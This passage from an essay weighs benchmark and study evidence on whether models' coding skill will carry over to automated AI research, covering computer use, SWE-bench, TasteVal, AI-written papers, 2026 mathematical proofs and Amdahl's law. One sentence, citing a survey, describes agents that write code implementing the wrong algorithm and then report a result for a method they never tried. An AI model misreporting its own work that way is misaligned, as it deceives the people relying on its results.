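Computer use has improved considerably since then. OSWorld tests small jobs, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet. People complete about 73% of them, taking a median of about 112 seconds, while the best systems completed just over 40% when Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* compared the two. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0% on a corrected version of the test, slightly above the human figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the successor test, OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

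Some of this progress may still be progress with text, because a model that is good at code can avoid much of the clicking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, examined the original OSWorld in 2025 and found that a model could do about 15% of the tasks entirely by typing commands, and another 30% largely by writing scripts.

The change was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games made of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions, and has to work out the controls and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, launched it in March 2026 and reported that people could solve every game, while leading models scored under 1%. The scoring made the gap look wider than a count of solved levels would, because it compares the number of actions with a human baseline and squares the ratio:

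score for a level = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person to finish a level scores only 1%. Even allowing for this strict scoring, the early models were clearly bad at the games. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model with a verified score of 100%, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%. The difference of almost 30 points between Astra's two scores means that a good part of its perfect score depended on how the developers connected it to the games.

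ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can explore a game and work out its rules, and the games contain hardly any language. People see the games as images, but a program can give a model the colours as a grid of numbers, which it reads as text. The result is therefore good evidence that models can quickly master puzzles that nobody explains in words, but weak evidence that they have become good at seeing.

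Robots are further behind. The BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025 tested control software on 50 household chores in a simulated home, and its organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations by people operating the simulated robot. The winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores. The simulated robots didn't have to deal with worn motors or slippery plates, so the score probably overstates how well they would do in a real home. The result is also a year old and may be out of date.

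The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of office work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. Each AI agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 led with 3.75% early in 2026.

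Task length explains only part of this. GPT-5, one of the agents in the first round, had a software horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so METR's curve would predict about 20% success on software tasks of 11.5 hours. It completed 1.7% of the freelance projects. Unlike METR's tasks, many of the projects required a picture, a video or a three-dimensional model, and none came with a test that the agent could run on its own work. The effects of these two differences are hard to separate.

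The gap between text and other work is closing for tasks done on a screen. Models have passed the human score on the first major test of computer use, and they took eight months to beat ARC-AGI-3. The gap shows less sign of closing in the physical world. Tesla's driving software was improving several times more slowly than models' coding in 2025, and robots still had trouble with simulated chores. The low scores on freelance work come from models that the leading companies have since replaced, so they don't show how large the gap is now.

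### Coding, from one function to a whole project

The order also matters within coding, because "models can code" has meant different things. HumanEval, the test OpenAI wrote for Codex in 2021, tested models on writing one short function at a time. Professional programmers rarely get such a request, and usually have to find the right place in a program that other people wrote and change it without breaking anything else.

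*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests that kind of work with 2,294 problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and the report, and edits the files to fix the problem. A solution succeeds if it passes the tests that came with the real fix and doesn't break any tests that passed before. Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, solved about 2% of the problems.

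Some of the problems turned out to be unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that required unstated details. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that programmers had checked. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the leading score more than doubled in about 15 months.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Further gains in scores could therefore reflect memorization or lucky guesses about what a faulty test required. The tests were also too lenient. As Reed noted, maintainers would reject almost half of the passing solutions, and the usual reasons were poor code quality and disregard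 for the project's conventions.

The coding company Cognition tried to measure that difference directly. Its FrontierCode 2.0, launched in October 2026, grades a model's change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it into the shared code. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Weaker models had scored far higher on SWE-bench Verified. The two tests use different problems, so the gap doesn't reflect the stricter standard alone, but it fits what the maintainers said about the older solutions.

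Models now also write whole programs. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR described in April 2026, a model has to rebuild an existing program that it can run but whose code it can't see. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. The researchers guessed this would take an engineer between 2 and 17 weeks, much longer than the model's 12-hour horizon. But the task suits a model unusually well, since it can compare its program's output with the original's as often as it likes.

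Together, MirrorCode and FrontierCode show that a model can write a very large program when it can check every step against an exact standard, but may still fail to make a small change that a project's maintainers would want to keep.

### Tests of research engineering

Research engineering is closer to the gateway argument than fixing bugs in ordinary software. Four tests approach it in different ways.

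METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has seven tasks, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip or using small experiments to choose the settings for a larger model. METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents were good at trying many things quickly, but the experts benefited more from extra time.

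RE-Bench's tasks are now among those METR uses to measure time horizons. A horizon of a working week is well beyond RE-Bench's eight-hour tasks, so the benchmark can no longer show where the best models fail. METR (2026) used other tests to review Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, including a limited version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible.

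OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compares AI agents with people who entered machine learning contests on the website Kaggle. An agent enters 75 past contests, with tasks such as classifying images or predicting prices, and earns a medal in each one where its result would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. The best early agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests. By January 2026, an agent called ML-Master 2.0 had reached 56.4%, according to *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026). Many of the contests are years old, and an agent can use methods that nobody had at the time, so a medal doesn't show that the agent would beat today's specialists.

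*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, asks an agent to reproduce from scratch the results of 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference. The papers' original authors helped divide the work into 8,316 separate items, which a language model grades. The best agent on the full test, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. As on RE-Bench, the model was ahead at first, but people later overtook it.

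Agents have since caught up on part of this work. *DeepCode* (2025) describes an agent that scored 75.9% on a lighter version of PaperBench, compared with 72.4% for the human experts. The lighter version grades only the code. It doesn't test whether the code runs or reproduces the paper's results, which is where a misunderstanding of the paper would show.

In the three older tests, agents solve a set problem or repeat known work. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more freedom. An agent starts with a program that trains a small language model for ten minutes on one chip, and gets 100 experiments to improve the program. It works towards one of nine goals, such as the smallest model, the least memory or the shortest training time. Whatever the goal, the model must predict text nearly as well as the original, with a cross-entropy below 1.05 bits per byte, and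 stay within limits on other resources.

Agents using Claude Opus 5 reduced the model from 50.3 million parameters to 13.2 million in one search, cut the computation per token by 78% in another, and cut training time from 600 seconds to 210 in a third. A standard program for tuning settings, with no language model, got only to 26.4 million parameters because it could only adjust a fixed list of numbers, while the agents could rewrite the design. In one case they replaced eight blocks of the network with a single block used eight times, and let the model learn how much weight to give each use. Researchers had been exploring similar designs.

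The agents' findings also helped in a new search. Given a library of them and an hour of training time, it produced a model of the original size that predicted text better than the reference, at 0.9112 bits per byte against 0.9295. The winning programs from the original searches did less well when the researchers simply trained them for longer. After half an hour, one had needed 43% less data than the reference to reach the same quality, but by the end of the hour it had fallen behind because its training schedule suited short runs.

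The results depended on how an agent organised its work. The simplest method, which changes one thing at a time and keeps what helps, came second of the six with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. AutoScientists, which coordinates several agents, came first with Opus 5 but fifth with GPT-6 Astra, where it used only about 30 of its 100 experiments on average. Chen, Ge and colleagues conclude that these systems could be improved a lot. They compare the agents with a reference program and each other, but not with human experts, so the reductions don't show how a good researcher would have done with the same 100 experiments.

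On all four tests, models do much of the engineering that a researcher might assign. In the oldest results, they were already ahead of people over short periods, and in the later ones they stay useful for longer. These results strongly support the gateway argument's conclusion about engineering, though benchmarks like these can't show where the skill came from.

### What the tests leave out

In all of these tests, someone has already chosen the goal. An agent in Auto-Research Arena has to find a way to make the model smaller, but it doesn't have to decide whether a smaller model is worth a week of the team's time. A real request may be as vague as "find out why the last run was worse". Someone then has to decide what would count as an answer before anyone can write an automatic test.

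The work is also self-contained. METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer can do them, which is fair to both people and models. But most research code belongs to a larger system shared by many people, who know which parts are fragile and why someone made an odd choice. FrontierCode comes closest to testing whether a model can work in such a system, and even the best model fails about half the time. The experiments are also small. Ten minutes on one chip involves none of the hardware faults or arguments over computing time that come with a large run.

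Finally, a program can check only some of what matters. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, gives the example of code that runs without errors but implements the wrong algorithm. An automatic test may miss this, and the agent will then report a result for a method it never tried.

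Epoch AI tested how much these omissions matter by giving models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of ability. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but these are the leading models of late 2026, and the graders knew the work.

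In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google about their own staff's tasks to quantify the difference. He estimates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. The exact ratios should be treated with caution because Naam took the benchmark horizons from an extrapolation based on a general index of ability, not from direct measurements. But a large gap would be expected, since METR itself warns against reading its horizons as hours of ordinary professional work.

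### Text or checkability?

Coding and mathematics are done in text, and a program can usually check the results, so models' early success at them doesn't show which feature mattered. The gateway argument depends on it being text. If checkability mattered more, a model's skill with language would be weak evidence of which work it will master next. Tasks with only one of these features help to separate the two explanations.

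| | A program can check the result | People have to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly text | Software: horizon of about a working week | Judging philosophical arguments: below people |
| Little text | ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100% in eight months. Simulated chores: 26% in 2025 | Freelance projects, many of them visual: under 4% in early 2026 |

The philosophical arguments come from METR's November update. Judging an argument requires only language, yet models did worse than people. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). There are few tasks of this kind, and models are improving at them. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline on designing tests, whereas every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier.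 Still, if skill with language were enough, models should have mastered this work at about the same time as coding.

ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, involves hardly any language, but a program scores it, and models went from failure to mastery within a year. This suggests that checkability, more than language, explains which work models master first. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, similarly reports that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Kong and colleagues also find that AI does best on structured tasks with outside checks, and much worse on open-ended research.

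Automatic checks aren't enough for models to master a task, either. A simulator can check whether the dishes are in the cupboard, but robots still did badly at the household chores. WebArena's tasks also had automatic checks, and models were poor at them in early 2025. Practice helps a model only if it sometimes succeeds, and recorded examples can bring it to that point. The chores came with 10,000 demonstrations, far fewer examples than the internet offered for coding.

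Text and checkability probably mattered at different times. This fits the periods Paleka describes, in which broad training on text came first and practice on verifiable tasks came later. The order in which models master subjects varies even among those that have both features. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra had the highest mathematics score on Epoch AI's index while Claude Fable 5.1 was still ahead in software.

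The second premise is therefore true of the past, at least for the kinds of work that anyone has measured, but it is a poor guide to what comes next. Research engineering has both text to learn from and results that can be checked automatically, so its rapid progress is unsurprising. There is also plenty of text about choosing a research question, but no automatic way to check the choice, which makes it more like judging philosophical arguments than writing code.

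## Experiments and cases: can models judge what to research?

Sceptics can accept that models are good at research engineering and still deny that they are close to doing AI research. They argue that choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results require research judgement, which doesn't come with skill at coding. If they are right, a model that writes perfect code will still waste its computing time on the wrong experiments. The Princeton study largely fits this view, since its agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on two open questions.

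Most tests can't settle whether models can judge what to research, because an agent's score also depends on how well it codes. A fair test has to hold coding ability constant. Otherwise, an agent may do badly because its code had a bug and not because it chose a poor experiment, and a fast coder can make up for poor choices by trying more experiments.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits the work between two agents. The model being tested is the Researcher, which decides which experiments to run and interprets the results but never writes or runs the code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment as described and reports what happened, without drawing conclusions or suggesting what to try next. Two other models check the messages between them. One rejects experiment descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder,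 and the other rejects reports that contain advice.

The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that solutions can't leak into training data, but they published a similar task that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the model's average prediction penalty on good text, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide how much to filter and how often to repeat the Zulu. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline for later experiments.

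Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip for training AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and the same budget. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, usually with six runs per task.

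Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach the same score

Suppose the expert reaches a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, meaning the model gets as much out of each hour of computing as the expert gets out of two. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. For example, the expert needed only about 7% of the budget, or just under three hours, to match the final score of OpenAI's o1, so o1's multiplier is 0.07. Very weak models would all look alike on this measure, so they compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results to the human scale.

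They also report a final score that doesn't factor in computing time, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
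| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts, since no other model in the table has its whole interval above 1. It also cost far less, averaging $282 per run compared with $9,123 for an expert. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier can differ enormously from task to task, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

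Final scores show no such acceleration and have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both trends can be right because progress slows late in a run, when a small lead in score can take many hours of computing to gain. Opus 5.5 finished only 14% above the best experts but matched their results in less than half the time. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching a good result, while the result itself has improved more slowly. Speed is valuable to a company that is short of chips, but it helps less with a problem on which the best available result still isn't good enough.

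### How the models used their experiments

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. Training the same network twice from different random starting values gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. The people with the strongest runs measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and finish them all, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. So a model can match the experts overall and still be worse at part of what the sceptics had in mind.

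Jaffe and Sherburn found no inventions in the models' work. They had another model search the literature and classify 540 submissions by how far they departed from published methods. Some tuned a known recipe, while others combined several published components or altered one. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions contained no new components either. About 72% combined published components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% altered a component. Forty hours on one chip may simply favor careful recombination by models and experts alike.

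Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models can predict how an experiment will turn out, an ability Ziming Liu thinks automated researchers lack. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked for the next score. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of this gap and, on the current trend, would close 90% of it around October 2030. Prediction has improved much more slowly than the compute multiplier, so better prediction probably explains little of the recent jump.

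Reasoning at greater length did help. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier rose from 0.58 at low reasoning effort, where a model writes relatively little before acting, to 0.97 at medium effort, and higher still at maximum effort. Jaffe and Sherburn then made the model keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a further 38%, though this gain could be due to chance. These results give the gateway argument some support, because the model does this reasoning in language. They don't show that it learned to reason this way from ordinary prose, since developers also train such models on problems with checkable answers.

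In the main test, the Researcher sees a score after each submission, but real researchers often have to decide for themselves what to measure. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and its results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The models were also at a disadvantage in the comparison, because the experts could still see their scores.

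TasteVal's biggest limitation is that Jaffe and Sherburn supply the problem. A high compute multiplier is useful only if the problem is worth solving, and they say that picking such problems is a significant part of research taste that they don't measure.

Feedback is also unusually quick and clean. Scoring typically takes under ten minutes, and everything fits on one chip. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, so it could recover from several bad guesses, whereas someone planning a large training run may get only one attempt.

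### Ideas that only sound good

An earlier experiment tested the ideas models propose when they can't try anything first. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford asked researchers and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for new research ideas about prompting, which means getting better results from a model by changing its instructions. Experts who read the proposals rated the agent's as more novel and, on average, more exciting. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports what happened when people then carried out the ideas.

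In the study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea without being told its source. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got one from the agent. They could change details, such as which dataset to use, but had to keep the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

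| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas, as proposals | People's ideas, carried out | Agent's ideas, as proposals | Agent's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The agents' ideas fell far more in score than the human ideas on every measure, and these differences are too large to be due to chance. The agent's ideas also ended up scoring slightly lower than the human ones, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

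The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. People who read a proposal tended to assume that the method would work, and one said that the score depended on it. After the experiments, nearly all reviewers considered the results. The agent's "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for instance, was little better than prompting a model to show empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had raised at the proposal stage.

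The agent was also worse at planning what a small team could do in three months. Six of its 24 proposals called for human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, whom the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. In at least one case, the native speakers had been a large part of the proposal's appeal. But Si and colleagues found the same gap when they left out those six projects.

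So a model can write proposals that impress experts without having a good sense of what will work. That fits Harry Collins's experience of passing as a gravitational-wave physicist without being able to do the physics. Judging untested ideas is hard for people too. The experts' ratings of the proposals only weakly predicted the ratings of the finished projects, and among the agent's ideas, the more exciting proposals tended to turn out worse. A company that asked its researchers to pick the best of a model's proposals would therefore often pick badly.

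The agent used a model from 2024, and GPT-4o, also from 2024, has a compute multiplier of only 0.06 on TasteVal. Repeating the experiment with a current model might well give a different result. The experiment also covered only prompting, which takes little computing power, and the agent never saw a result that could have changed its judgment.

### A system that writes whole papers

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe a system that does get to see its results. The AI Scientist, built mainly at the Japanese company Sakana AI, takes a broad research theme and produces a finished paper:

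1. It generates ideas with an experimental plan for each, searches a database of papers, and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. It writes a basic version of the code and tunes its settings. It then runs the main experiments, followed by others that remove one component at a time to see which matter. At each stage it tries several versions in parallel, and a model picks the most promising one to continue from.
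3. It plots the results, writes the paper section by section and looks for work to cite.
4. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, scores the paper.

With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of its AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The other two scored below it. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the higher-scoring paper if the team hadn't withdrawn it as planned.

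This was the first time a paper written entirely by AI had passed such a review, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At that rate, about two of every three typical submissions would have been accepted. The team's own researchers thought none of the system's three papers was good enough for the main conference. The system's usual failings included naive or underdeveloped ideas, code that didn't implement the idea correctly, weak methods and inaccurate citations.

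People also chose the theme, which was the workshop's own, and the most promising outputs at each stage, but they didn't edit the ideas, code or text. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers along with many others, at greater cost. That is true, but somebody would then have had to find the good ones, which is a large part of research judgement.

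The Automated Reviewer could in principle take over that job. Its decisions on past conference papers were about as accurate as human reviewers'. Yamada and colleagues measured this by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on papers the conference accepted and papers it rejected. The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on older papers and 66% on papers from 2025, which can't have been in its model's training data. Human reviewers scored 66% in a comparable experiment.

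But the Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers made opposite mistakes, despite their similar averages. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer passed 52% of those the conference had rejected and turned down only 17% of those it had accepted. The human reviewers passed 17% of the rejected papers and turned down 52% of the accepted ones. A lenient reviewer is a poor filter for a system that can produce hundreds of papers, most of them weak. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) mentions that models reviewing papers also concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. Yamada and colleagues also found that newer models wrote better papers, but their evidence comes from the Automated Reviewer.

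### Mathematics

Mathematics is better suited than AI research to a system that works in text. A proof consists of text and symbols, and checking it doesn't require a training run. If the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, a computer can check every step. So if skill with language is enough for original research in any field, it should be enough in mathematics.

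Models made major progress in mathematics in 2026, and Williams (2026) lists the main results in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In May, an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, posed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859. The hypothesis specifies where a certain function equals zero, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the expected number.

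The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes one of several independent checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, separately written checker found no errors in the steps the theorems depend on.

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science. The proofs show that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square grid of numbers, when the grid is large. The question had been open since the late 1970s.

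People had chosen all of the famous problems long before any model worked on them. The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes were on a list of seven problems with a prize of $1 million each. Alpöge had been drawn to the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A mathematician who takes on such a problem doesn't have to judge whether it matters, because generations of others already have.

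Alpöge also did much of the work of choosing an approach. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account, in which he wrote that he had steered himself and Claude toward combining two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and had found the right setting for trying this on the real one. From there, he wrote, Claude increasingly took the lead and "far outpaced me near the finish line". He gave the example of Claude proposing the length of a chain of constructions on which the argument depends, and said there had been tens of such moments.

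Claude's suggestions about how to set up the argument were therefore a kind of research judgement, though within a plan that Alpöge had laid out. Some of the earlier inspiration may also have come from AI, since his timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement on October 6 about a related method.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI couldn't have solved the problem alone and that a brilliant mathematician with brilliant instincts drove the process. He also thinks the success depended on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which most fields have no equivalent of. His point about Lean seems right, and it applies to much of AI research, where nobody can prove that a training method will work on a larger model.

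His first point is harder to assess, because nobody has reported how far Claude would have got without Alpöge. Other results from the same autumn needed much less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. A single prompt leaves little room for steering, so the models must have found most of the approach to those problems themselves.

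Checking a proof is also easier than learning from it. Torres notes that the Lean checks establish that the code proves the hypothesis but don't explain how. Rubinstein has been writing a readable account of the proof with help from Claude and other models. His November 22 draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove. Williams reports that mathematicians expect to spend months looking for ideas they can use elsewhere. Interpreting a result includes deciding which of those ideas matter, which Lean checks can't do.

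### Choosing the problem

Results in mathematics and on TasteVal show that models can decide what to try next when someone has set a goal and progress is easy to check. On small problems in AI research, the best models do this more efficiently than strong human researchers. This contradicts the broad form of the sceptics' claim, which included designing experiments among the skills coding models would lack. The evidence on interpreting results is mixed, because models use clear scores well but are careless about noise. How well they choose problems is still largely unknown.

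The AI Scientist came closest to choosing what to research, but it worked within a theme that people had set, and its ideas were often naive. Jaffe and Sherburn mention several other tests of research taste, most of them backward-looking. In some, a model ranks finished papers, and another checks whether a model's ideas resemble papers that later became influential. Anthropic's forward-looking test, TASTE, compares models' judgements of safety research proposals with experts' preferences. But Si and colleagues found that experts' opinions of untested proposals were a poor guide to how the projects turned out, so a model could score well on such a test by learning to share the experts' mistakes.

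Choosing a problem also requires judging whether anyone can solve it yet. Mowshowitz reports that when someone asked Claude how likely such an effort was to prove the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A model that chose its problems using this estimate would not have tried the Riemann hypothesis. Human forecasts were also too pessimistic. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted one might come in 2050. Alpöge chose to work on it and was right when nearly everyone else was wrong, but a single success can't show how much of that was judgement and how much was luck.

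A proper test would have models and people each choose problems, then carry out all the projects and wait to see which results other researchers use. Si and colleagues needed 43 researchers and several months for a similar test of ideas on topics they had fixed in advance. Agents can now do much of that work, and a TasteVal run with the best model costs about $300, so the experiments are no longer the main obstacle. The wait is harder to shorten, because it can take years to find out whether a problem was worth solving.

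## Formal models: how much faster coding can speed up research

The fourth premise of the gateway argument is that doing coding and research tasks is enough to speed up AI progress. Models are best at research engineering, so we can consider a case where AI makes coding much faster and changes nothing else. Simple arithmetic then shows how much faster research would go.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a computation that they can share. The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose a project takes one year, and coding takes up a share f of it. If AI makes coding s times faster, the coding shrinks to f/s of a year, while the rest still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new time gives Amdahl's law:

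speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding is half the work and becomes 8 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the other half of the work would remain, so the project could go at most twice as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share becomes 8 times faster | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
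|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 5 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 20 |

When coding is half the work, even infinitely fast coding speeds up research only slightly more than coding that is 8 times faster. It helps much more if AI can take on a larger share of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this difference in a model of AI research, where better technology lets AI do more research with the same computing power and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Halving that share doubles the greatest possible speed-up.

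The limit matters most for extreme forecasts. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI research eventually goes hundreds of times faster. A discussion thread under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, called *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, gives an example in which research consists of 200 activities and AI is little help with 10 of them. If those 10 make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster. But this assumes that the last 1% takes as long as before. If AI did it no better than people but 30 times faster, the limit would rise to 3,000 times.

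The result also depends on whether one measures coding's share of working hours or of calendar time. Coding might fill half of a researcher's working hours but only a quarter of the project's calendar time, because the researcher has to wait weeks for training runs to finish. If coding took no time, the project would then be only a third faster, unless the researcher worked on something else during the wait.

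Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When coding gets faster, though, researchers do more of it. They might write a program to check thousands of outputs instead of reading a few hundred themselves, or try ideas that used to take too long to implement. The law leaves out this benefit, so it can underestimate the speed-up. But researchers were already writing the code they needed most, so the extra code is probably worth less per line, and anyone who measures progress by the amount of code will overestimate it.

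### Eight times as much code

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to account for both effects. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and asked how much more research each person was getting done.

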